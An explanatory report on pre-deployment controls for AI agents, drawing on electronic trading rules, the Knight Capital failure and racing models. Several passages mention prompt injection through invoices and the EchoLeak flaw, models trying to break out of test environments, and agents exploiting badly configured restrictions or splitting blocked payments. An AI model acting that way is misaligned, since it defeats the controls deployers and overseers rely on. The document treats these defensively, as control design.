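# Pre-deployment controls for autonomous AI agents adopted under competitive pressure

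## What an autonomous agent does, and why electronic trading is the comparison

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools. If asked about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot replies with text, but an agent with access to the company's bank account can pay the invoice.

Usually one company, the provider, supplies the model or the agent, and another, the deployer, puts it to use. The deployer also sets the agent's autonomy, meaning the range of actions it may complete without a person approving each one. Autonomy matters most for consequential actions, which are those that move money, change or delete data, bind the company or affect outsiders, and that are hard or impossible to reverse. If an agent summarises a thousand invoices badly, someone loses an afternoon, but if it pays them incorrectly, the company has to pursue a thousand recipients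 to correct the payments.

So a deployer has to decide which controls must work before an agent gets that kind of power, often while competitors are giving the same power to their own agents. Securities firms faced a similar problem. They raced to let computers place orders, some suffered large failures, and regulators then required limits, tests and a way to stop the systems. No other industry has left as full a record of what happens when firms rush to automate consequential actions.

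### One action, from instruction to result

A retailer's accounts department might instruct an agent to pay the supplier invoices due this week. That instruction is the goal. The deployer adds constraints, such as paying only approved suppliers, and perhaps a budget. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, describes what follows as a loop of five stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. Here, software feeds the invoices and the supplier list to the model, which writes a plan to match each invoice to a delivery record and then pay the ones that match.

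At the "act" stage, the agent's language model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function, such as "make payment", and gives an account number and an amount. The model cannot access a bank account directly, so ordinary software around it reads the call, attaches a credential (a digital key that identifies the retailer to the bank) and sends the request. The bank's system checks the key and moves the money. The result, either a confirmation or an error, becomes part of the model's input for the next step.

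Nothing happens until the surrounding software sends the request, and any program placed at that point can refuse to send it. Afterwards the bank has little to judge the request by except the key. A payment the finance director wanted looks the same as one the model produced by misreading a decimal point, or one a fraudster induced by hiding an instruction in an invoice, which security researchers call prompt injection. Qi and colleagues cite a real example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email expose private data without a click from the user. They also point out that a small error early in the loop can grow into a high-impact action later. For example, if the supplier list is wrong, the money goes to the wrong place even if every later step is correct.

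### Where a control can sit

The earliest controls come before release, when the deployer tests the agent and chooses which tools and credentials it gets. An agent without a payment key, for example, cannot pay anyone. The deployer should test the agent again after a material change, a term from securities regulation for any change that may alter an automated system's behavior or risk. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, lists replacing a data feed and retraining a machine-learning component among its examples. By that standard, a new model version from the provider would clearly count.

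A pre-action check is a limit that software outside the agent tests before each action takes effect. For example, it might refuse any payment above £5,000, or any payment to someone who is not on an approved list. The check can be a hard block, which stops the action and which the person or desk that wants it done cannot override, or a soft block, which gives a warning and holds the action until someone chooses to go ahead. ESMA does not accept a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can lift it.

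Other controls work while the agent is running. Twenty payments may each stay within the limit and still add up to a sum that nobody intended, so a person or a program has to watch the whole sequence. The bluntest of these controls is the kill switch, which immediately stops one firm's system. In trading, it cancels unfilled orders and blocks new ones.

After an agent acts, only logs, alerts and whatever repair is possible remain. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of controls around simulated trading agents, distinguishes a gate, which checks an order before it reaches the market and may reject it, from a detector, which inspects the stream of orders afterwards and raises an alert. A detector can shorten a failure but cannot prevent the first bad payment, which may account for most of the loss when the action is consequential.

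Real systems combine these. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a classifier over its own tests to detect a model's attempts to break out of the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the flagged action before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

### Orders, brokers, venues and algorithms

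An order is an instruction to buy or sell a quantity of a security, often with a limit on the price. A trading venue, such as a stock exchange, matches buyers' orders with sellers'. Most investors cannot send orders to a venue themselves, so a broker with access does it for them. ESMA defines a trading algorithm as a computerised set of instructions that autonomously determines one or more parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity.

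Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a million shares. Bidding for all of them at once would push the price up, so an algorithm splits the trade into pieces and sends them to market over the day. The whole trade is called the parent order, and the pieces are called child orders. An agent's goal is a little like a parent order, and its tool calls are like child orders. In both cases, the customer has usually looked only at the overall instruction.

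Trading by algorithm still falls under the European rules when a person approves each order. ESMA notes that some firms might claim not to trade by algorithm because a trader authorises each order. It rejects this argument because a computer has still set the order's parameters. A company that calls its agent "supervised" because someone clicks a button to approve its actions would get no exemption under those rules.

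Two sets of rules matter most for the comparison. The Market Access Rule, US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5 of 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. RTS 6, made under a directive known as MiFID II, is the European Union's detailed rulebook for investment firms that trade by algorithm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a critical review of academic trading agents, reports that, at their core, the rules require American brokers to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, and European firms to run pre-trade controls (the trading name for pre-action checks) and keep a kill function. A circuit breaker, by contrast, belongs to the trading venue and pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far.

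### What makes the comparison useful

Trading algorithms send orders faster than anyone can read them, and a faulty one repeats its error until something stops it, as happened for 45 minutes at the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Agents repeat errors in the same way, but they resemble trading algorithms less in speed than people tend to assume. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that one trading system built on language models took more than four minutes per decision, which is very slow for an exchange. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. One person could keep up with that. But the longest stretches, roughly one in a thousand, had passed 45 minutes by January 2026, and a company may run hundreds of agents side by side. Agents therefore strain human supervision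 more through the volume of their work than through their speed.

Losses in trading also reach people who had no part in the decision. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, gives an example. In April 2025 an account on X with just over 1,100 followers posted a false report of a pause in US tariffs, and within minutes the S&P 500 share index swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up. The AFM blames trading models that picked up the rumour and reacted together. People were trading on it too, so it is unclear how much of the swing the models caused, but every investor who traded in those minutes got a distorted price. An agent's mistakes likewise affect suppliers, customers and website owners who never agreed to its deployment.

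A trading firm that adds a check to every order accepts a small delay, which a rival may avoid by skipping the check. Companies deploying AI face similar competitive pressure. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers in which 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects to stay competitive. Of that same group, 91% thought their company needed to approve, monitor and control AI more effectively.

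Perhaps the best reason to compare agents with electronic trading is that regulators document trading failures. They can demand a firm's records and publish what they find. ESMA's briefing grew out of a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, after which national regulators across the EU examined firms' pre-trade controls. By contrast, much of what the public knows about agent failures comes from the company responsible or from an angry customer, and neither has to tell the whole story.

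### Where it is weak

A trading order is unusually easy to check because it has a price and a size. A rule such as "reject anything more than 5% away from the last price" takes a line or two of code. Deleting a database table, promising a refund by email and changing a payroll program share no unit of measurement that a similar rule could use. A cap on payments carries over from trading almost unchanged, but there is no equivalent cap for the errors in an email. Experience from electronic trading therefore applies most directly to agents that pay or trade, and much less to agents that publish, delete or write software.

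A conventional trading algorithm follows fixed rules. If a limit rejects its order, the order stays rejected unless the programmers specified another response. An agent can plan around the rejection, and may try two smaller payments or a different tool. Anthropic reviewed records of its internal tests and found that models had exploited gaps in badly configured restrictions, though without compromising any outside system. Trading regulators are familiar with evasion, but mostly by people. ESMA warns against traders who split a blocked order so that each piece falls under the limit, and a firm can discipline a trader. The difference between trading algorithms and agents is shrinking, since AFM describes adaptive models replacing fixed rules in trading, and wants firms to prevent models from exploiting loopholes in their objectives.

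The weakness that should worry deployers most, though, is in the systems the agent acts on. Trading venues are few and regulated, and orders reach them through a broker. AFM observes that these intermediaries keep AI agents from reaching capital markets directly. The broker or the venue can refuse an order, and the venue can halt trading for everyone. An agent that sends email, edits code or fills in web forms acts on an enormous number of systems whose owners mostly have no duty to check what arrives, and no one can pause them all. The deployer must therefore build for itself the protection that the firm, broker and venue together provide in trading.

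### What companies let agents do in late 2026

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from May and June in which 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

How much those agents do alone is harder to establish. In the survey that Pogorelec reports, between 54% and 59% of managers, depending on the type of AI, said that their systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. Those figures reflect managers' beliefs about their own teams, and the categories include ordinary process automation. Closer studies find less autonomy. Of the twelve companies covered in *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review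 or fault analysis, with human review, tests or other guardrails on the output. None of the four reported an agent completing a stage of the development pipeline alone, and seven other companies were at a more basic level. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and in 16 of 20 case studies people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. That study is a year old, so its findings may be out of date.

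Anthropic has the largest sample, 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Almost half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved somewhere. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls with a limited view of the customers' wider systems.

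Not all organisations are moving towards more autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among organisations that deploy agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes to live systems through without human review, while 42% expected to keep that review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. The doubling within a month is somewhat suspect, because the two figures come from separate groups of self-selected readers.

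Finance is more cautious with autonomous AI than its history might suggest. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use it for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. The speech based this finding on FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body that drew on discussions with its members. They mostly described AI as a component of larger trading systems, with price and size limits outside the AI that apply before its output reaches the market. Firms' accounts of their own restraint are weak evidence, but a regulator's survey is consistent with them. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) collected 836 uses of AI from European financial firms in 2025. Only ten were in algorithmic trading, and 5% of the total ran with the human "out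 of the loop".

Researchers have gone much further than the firms. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found 80 studies of systems that produce tradable decisions and had been tested in simulation, on past data or live.

Within about half a year, several retail brokers connected clients' AI agents to live trading accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*. None of the launches it covers lets an agent deposit, withdraw or move a client's money. When the article appeared, no regulator had written rules specifically for such agents.

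## Knight Capital's 45 minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Fourteen months later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, published *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that describes the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them.

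Artificial intelligence played no part in the Knight Capital incident. The case is useful to anyone choosing controls for an agent because the fault was simple and the firm had plenty of controls.

### Dormant code, a moved counter and a reused flag

Knight was changing its software because the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to launch a new service, the Retail Liquidity Program. Knight and a few rivals paid brokers for small investors' orders and filled them away from the exchange, which wanted some of that business back. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012) approved the program, which let trading firms offer small investors prices at least a tenth of a cent better than the exchange's best public quote. To let its customers take part, Knight had to alter SMARS, its order router, which received parent orders from the rest of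 the firm and sent child orders to the market.

The router's servers still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and other software could still call it.

Power Peg relied on a count of completed purchases to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router sent orders for 100 at a time, the code stopped after the fifth purchase. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence because another application needed it. After that, Power Peg, if called, would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, and the fault had no effect for seven years because nothing called the code.

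The new code of 2012 was meant to replace Power Peg. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. In the new code, "yes" would send the order to the exchange's new programme, but a server still running the old code would start Power Peg instead.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written installation procedure for the router that required a check, although other groups at the firm had written procedures. The staged installation did not reveal the error, presumably because customers could not use the programme before 1 August, so the server without the new code behaved like the others.

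### From 97 e-mails to 4 million executions

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. The router began to process some early orders for the programme, and an internal system sent automatic e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff had received 97 of them by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them later that morning to find the fault.

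When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received orders with the flag set to "yes" and started Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept sending child orders for each parent order, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this to the router.

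The faulty code processed 212 customer orders. From these, the router produced 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 19,000 executions per customer order. A press release from the SEC (2013) gives the figure as 4 million orders, but the settlement gives the number of orders only as "millions".

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

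The exchange noticed the problem quickly. According to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, and Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to locate the problem in their systems. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* cites two unnamed people who said staff looked through eight sets of software before they found it.

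During this search, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults, but this fault came from the eighth server, where the new code was missing. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so without the new code the other seven servers also started Power Peg. Reverting the software would have been safe only if Knight had first stopped the flagged orders or disconnected the router.

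The SEC gives no time for this step. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, report that trading volume on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute, 116% above it by the third, and six times the average at its peak at 9:58. A fault spreading from one server to eight could produce this rise, but so could other traders joining in, and the figures don't show which happened.

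By 10:15 trading volume was close to normal. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reports that Knight had disabled the faulty algorithm by then, while a newspaper report quoted on Slashdot says the exchange decided to shut the firm off after several calls. The SEC's order says only that Knight stopped sending the orders.

Most of the trades stood. According to Bloomberg News, the exchange reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the start of trading. Knight had to get rid of the remaining positions, and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount. Knight first put its loss at about $440 million, in a filing quoted by Mondo Visione, and told investors there had been substantial doubt about its survival. It later reported a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million, which included subsequent related costs. On 6 August,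 investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. The share price fell from $10.33 on the eve of the failure to $2.84 about two weeks later. The SEC's penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, at $12 million.

### Where Knight's controls sat

Before orders reached the router, Knight checked them for errors in the system that customers used, in its order management system and in the system that filled orders internally. All 212 customer orders were legitimate, so there were no errors for these checks to detect. The error arose inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the market.

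Knight did have a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best current price at the time the router received the parent order. The limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, which included all 212 of the parent orders involved. It would probably have done little anyway, because the average execution was for about 100 shares. A child order of that size at the going price looks normal, and only the total was absurdly large.

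A simple check can limit the total number of shares sent for each parent order. Software outside the router adds up the shares in the child orders and refuses to send any more once the sum reaches what the customer asked for. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The designers of such a check don't have to predict what might go wrong inside the router, whether old code, a bad flag or something nobody has thought of. A company whose agent pays invoices could similarly compare the money going out with the total of the approved invoices.

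Knight also had a limit that would have caught the problem almost at once if it had been connected to software that stopped orders. When Knight's systems could not match an execution to an unfilled customer order, they put it into a holding account known as the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in under a second, and even with a slow start it probably took no more than a minute. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. At that rate, blocking orders at $2 million would have held the loss to something like $140,000, plus any losses from orders already sent.

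Knight was able to build the link. According to a footnote to the order, certain strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when their losses pass a limit.

Knight relied instead on a monitoring screen called PMON, which showed positions only after trades had happened. Senior staff were watching it when the market opened and saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. The screen did not display the account's limit, so staff had to know it from memory. It sent no alerts and could not block orders. Under heavy trading, it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

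The remaining option was to disconnect the router, but Knight had no procedure for when its technical staff should cut a malfunctioning system off from the market, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, offers the partial excuse that Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at all times and must stay in the market unless there is a major error. This might explain a few minutes' hesitation, but a flood of unintended trades was clearly a major error, and the delay baffled other traders. One of them, David Lauer, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have been surprising.

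Before the Market Access Rule began to apply to Knight in July 2011, the firm's compliance department checked its controls for gaps and concluded that they met the rule. Staff largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, and a firm can pass this kind of assessment while lacking its most important control.

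### The $7.5 million warning

Knight had a smaller failure in October 2011, ten months earlier. It ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend using test data, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using that data by mistake. When trading began, the desk's system automatically generated price quotes from the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after an execution, and adding a check of the test data to the disaster recovery checklist. These changes were reasonable, but they did not affect the router. The SEC concluded that Knight had limited itself to changes that would prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring" and had not considered whether it could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or why.

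In October 2011, Knight lost $7.5 million because of a stale data file. If it had then asked how to stop erroneous orders whatever their cause, the obvious answer would have been a check at the point where orders leave the firm, and that check would have been in place by August 2012. This may be too neat, since firms have small accidents all the time and cannot redesign everything after each one, but this was a large loss.

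### Whether haste played a part

The timetable looks rushed. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July 2012, Knight began installing its code on 27 July, and the programme went live on 1 August, 29 days after approval. The exchange could have waited longer, because an earlier SEC notice (2012) allowed up to 90 days between approval and launch.

Knight also had a commercial reason to be ready on the first day. As Fortune pointed out at the time, the programme was partly meant to take business away from Knight and firms like it. Gandel counted 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules that year, each of which could force firms to update their systems (*In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, 2012). Christopher Nagy, who advised firms on those systems, told Gandel that the changes had to slow down "to give people time to test". James Angel, a finance professor, objected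 that the exchange had opened the programme to all stocks at once instead of starting with a few. Two months after the failure, Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, said that in a very competitive market, speed in launching products may compete with diligent testing (*Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*). But she was talking about the market as a whole, and in the same speech she put Knight's failure down to "basic technology 101 issues".

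Several facts suggest that the exchange was not to blame. It filed its proposal in October 2011, and its officials told Gandel that the details had been public since then, that Knight had tested the system successfully earlier in 2012, and that they had told firms to begin with a few specific stocks. The officials had the exchange's reputation to protect, but the filing date is on record. Knight knew about the programme by 7 March 2012, when its general counsel warned of the potential for unintended consequences in a letter quoted by The Trade, though the letter was about market rules, not software. Knight's rivals faced the same launch date and do not appear to have had similar trouble. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said the mishap was not the exchange's fault.

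Knight would also have lost little trading by missing the first few days. Financial Advisor's *BATS Plans Retail Stock Program to Rival NYSE Initiative* reports that almost 2.7 million shares were traded through the programme on 9 August, saving investors an average of $0.0016 a share. That is about $4,300 for the day. Knight may have worried more about losing brokers to a rival that was ready.

The SEC does not name haste as a cause in its order, and most of the faults it lists do not look like the result of haste. Knight left the old code in place in 2003 and moved the counter in 2005, long before the programme was conceived. Knight had no second-person check on router installations, so haste could not have caused it to skip one. The 1 August deadline may have made the technician's slip more likely, though there is no direct evidence of that. It is more plausible that competitive pressure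 acted over years, leading the firm to spend on faster trading and put off deleting old code and writing procedures. The SEC does tell brokers in the order to invest enough in technology and compliance, which fits this explanation, but it does not say that competition kept Knight from doing so.

### What would have caught each failure

The SEC names several measures that could have prevented the loss or revealed the fault: a simple double-check of the installation, proper monitoring of the e-mails, and a retest in 2005. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's critique, objects to this kind of reasoning, drawing on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that listing what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did. The objection is fair, and the table below does not explain why Knight's staff thought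 their system was safe. But a company deciding what to build before it gives an agent access to money needs such a list. The entries on the flag and on deleting old code are inferences from the facts in the SEC's order; the rest closely follow the SEC's criticisms.

| Failure at Knight | Control that would have caught it | When it could first have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Unused code stayed on live servers, where other software could call it | Deletion of code that the firm no longer uses | 2003 |
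| Knight moved the share counter and did not retest Power Peg | A new test after every material change | 2005 |
| After the test-data loss, Knight fixed only that exact problem | A review of every system that could send erroneous orders | October 2011 |
| The new code reused a flag that could still start the old code | A new flag, or proof that the old code was gone from every server | Before installation in July 2012 |
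| One of eight servers did not get the new code | A second person to check the installation | 27 July to 1 August 2012 |
| Staff did not act on 97 error e-mails | Alerts that go to someone with a duty to respond | 8:01 on 1 August |
| The router kept trading for customers whose orders were complete | A pre-action check that compares orders leaving the router with those entering it | Seconds after 9:30 |
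| The $2 million account limit had no link to the order system | A hard block on new orders once the account reaches its limit | Probably within the first minute |
| The monitoring screen showed no limits and sent no alerts | Limits on the screen and automatic alerts | The first few minutes |
| Staff removed good code and searched for the fault while the router was still trading | A written procedure to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards | About 9:35, when the exchange called |

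## How competition leads firms to deploy before controls are ready

Knight Capital had 29 days to prepare for the exchange's new programme, but the evidence that haste caused its failure is weak. The worry about competition rests on a more general argument that even a careful company can have good reason to deploy an agent before its controls are ready if a rival might do so first.

### A two-firm example

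In a hypothetical example, two companies sell the same service, and each can either hand part of the work to an AI agent now or wait a few months to fit controls. If both wait or both deploy now, neither gains an advantage and each earns 10. If only one deploys now, it takes customers from the other and earns 14, while the other earns 5. A company that deploys without controls also bears an expected loss, L, equal to the probability of an accident times what the accident would cost that company.

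| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 5 |
| Company deploys now | 14 − L | 10 − L |

If the rival waits, deploying earns 14 − L instead of 10, so it is the better choice when L is below 4. If the rival deploys, deploying earns 10 − L instead of 5, so it is better when L is below 5. When L is below 4, then, a company earns more by deploying whatever its rival does. With L at 3, both deploy and earn 7 each, although both would have earned 10 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or badly informed.

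When L is above 5, waiting is better whatever the rival does. When L is between 4 and 5, each company does best by copying the other, so both may wait or both may deploy, depending on what each expects the other to do. If a company thinks its rival will deploy with probability p, deploying earns 14 − 4p − L on average and waiting earns 10 − 5p, so deploying is better when p is greater than L − 4. If L is 4.5, for example, deploying is better when the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to deploy. A believable rumour of a competitor's launch could therefore lead a company to deploy, and a competitor's believable promise to wait could persuade it to wait too.

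L covers only what the company itself loses. Suppose an uncontrolled agent causes expected harm of 12, and three-quarters of it falls on customers, suppliers and other outsiders. L is then 3, so the company deploys. If both companies do this, they earn 14 between them instead of 20, and outsiders lose 18. If each company had to pay for all the harm its agent caused, L would be 12 and both would wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harm to third parties from AI as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society. Bankruptcy also keeps some of the harm from the very worst accidents out of L, since a company cannot lose more than it owns.

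The length of the head start matters as much as L. If a check takes an afternoon to install, a rival has almost no time to win customers, so the 14 would shrink towards 10 and even a small L would make waiting worthwhile. Waiting is much harder when a control takes six months to build.

### What the racing models add

The best-known formal model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

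A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that makes a tiny cut to its safety level raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team also adds risk equal to the cut in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

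The table uses the paper's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2, so the widest possible gap in skill counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more competitors usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts them to stay ahead. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their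 own. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms also shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The model only loosely fits a company that wants an agent to pay its invoices. Armstrong and colleagues assume one finish line, one winner and a disaster that is equally bad for every team, but many companies can profit from agents at once, and most would survive a rival's accident. They also assume that precautions slow a team down, so the model cannot be evidence that they do. The teams choose only once, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a fuller version could include a dynamic process, uncertain information and enmity that varies between teams.

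*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other over time as they advance a technology. The further the leader advances, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does, as in the two-firm example with L below 4. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too, which resembles the range between 4 and 5. The model has no equivalent of L above 5, because a firm that stops alone still faces the disaster its rival may cause.

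In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps for firms to know whether their rivals have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, since the first to stop knows that the other will notice and follow. If they find out too slowly, both may carry on until the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues studied the effect of knowing how capable rivals are, so the two results don't conflict. By analogy, companies deploying agents might do more good by showing competitors which controls they have adopted than by advertising how far ahead they are.

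Trust also matters, because both firms race to disaster if each thinks it fairly likely that its rival will never stop. The chief executives of two leading AI developers described a similar problem in January 2026, when they were asked about a hypothetical pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

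These models all assume that firms weigh risk sensibly, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned the player more right away. It also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

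An unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round did predict an unsafe choice by the player, nearly doubling the odds in the fullest statistical models. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but despite the paper's title, the evidence for that is weaker, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest models. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and the 338 players in the analysis were not running companies. Still, if managers behave at all similarly, a large L will restrain them less than the two-firm example implies.

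### What the speed race in trading measured

Trading provides better data on competitive races than AI does, though on a narrower kind of race. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Cramton, Budish and Shim studied two securities that both track the S&P 500 share index. When one price jumps, the other lags for an instant, and the fastest trader can profit from the gap. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical gap shortened from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Firms were spending more and more on speed to compete for the same profits, about $75 million a year for this one pair. The economists call the race a prisoner's dilemma and argue that investors ultimately pay for it through worse prices.

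Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured speed races between trading firms across a whole market. They obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including the failed orders that ordinary market data leave out, so they could identify the losers too. A typical large stock had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about a fifth of trading in these stocks. They estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that the sums at stake in share markets worldwide were about $5 billion a year.

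These figures show that firms will spend heavily for a tiny lead and that the spending can leave customers worse off. They do not measure safety, because neither study counted erroneous orders, skipped tests or missing limits. A fast firm may have excellent controls. Cramton and colleagues suggested that holding auctions at short intervals would remove an incentive to sacrifice robust code for speed, but they did not measure how often firms do so.

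In trading, a check that adds 10 millionths of a second can turn a win into a loss. Agents rarely face that problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 66% of deployed agents had users who would accept a response time of minutes or longer, so a check that takes a second creates almost no competitive disadvantage. Firms deploying agents compete mainly on launch date, which puts the controls that take weeks to design and test most at risk.

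### Pressure and readiness in companies

Evidence that companies deploy too early comes mostly from surveys, and the best of them measure something slightly different. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the British government's technology department, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Within that group, only 24% had "cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks of using AI. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, a third had no plans for any. The question covered all kinds of AI, and companies still considering AI have little need for controls yet, so the share with controls is probably higher than 24% among companies with working agents.

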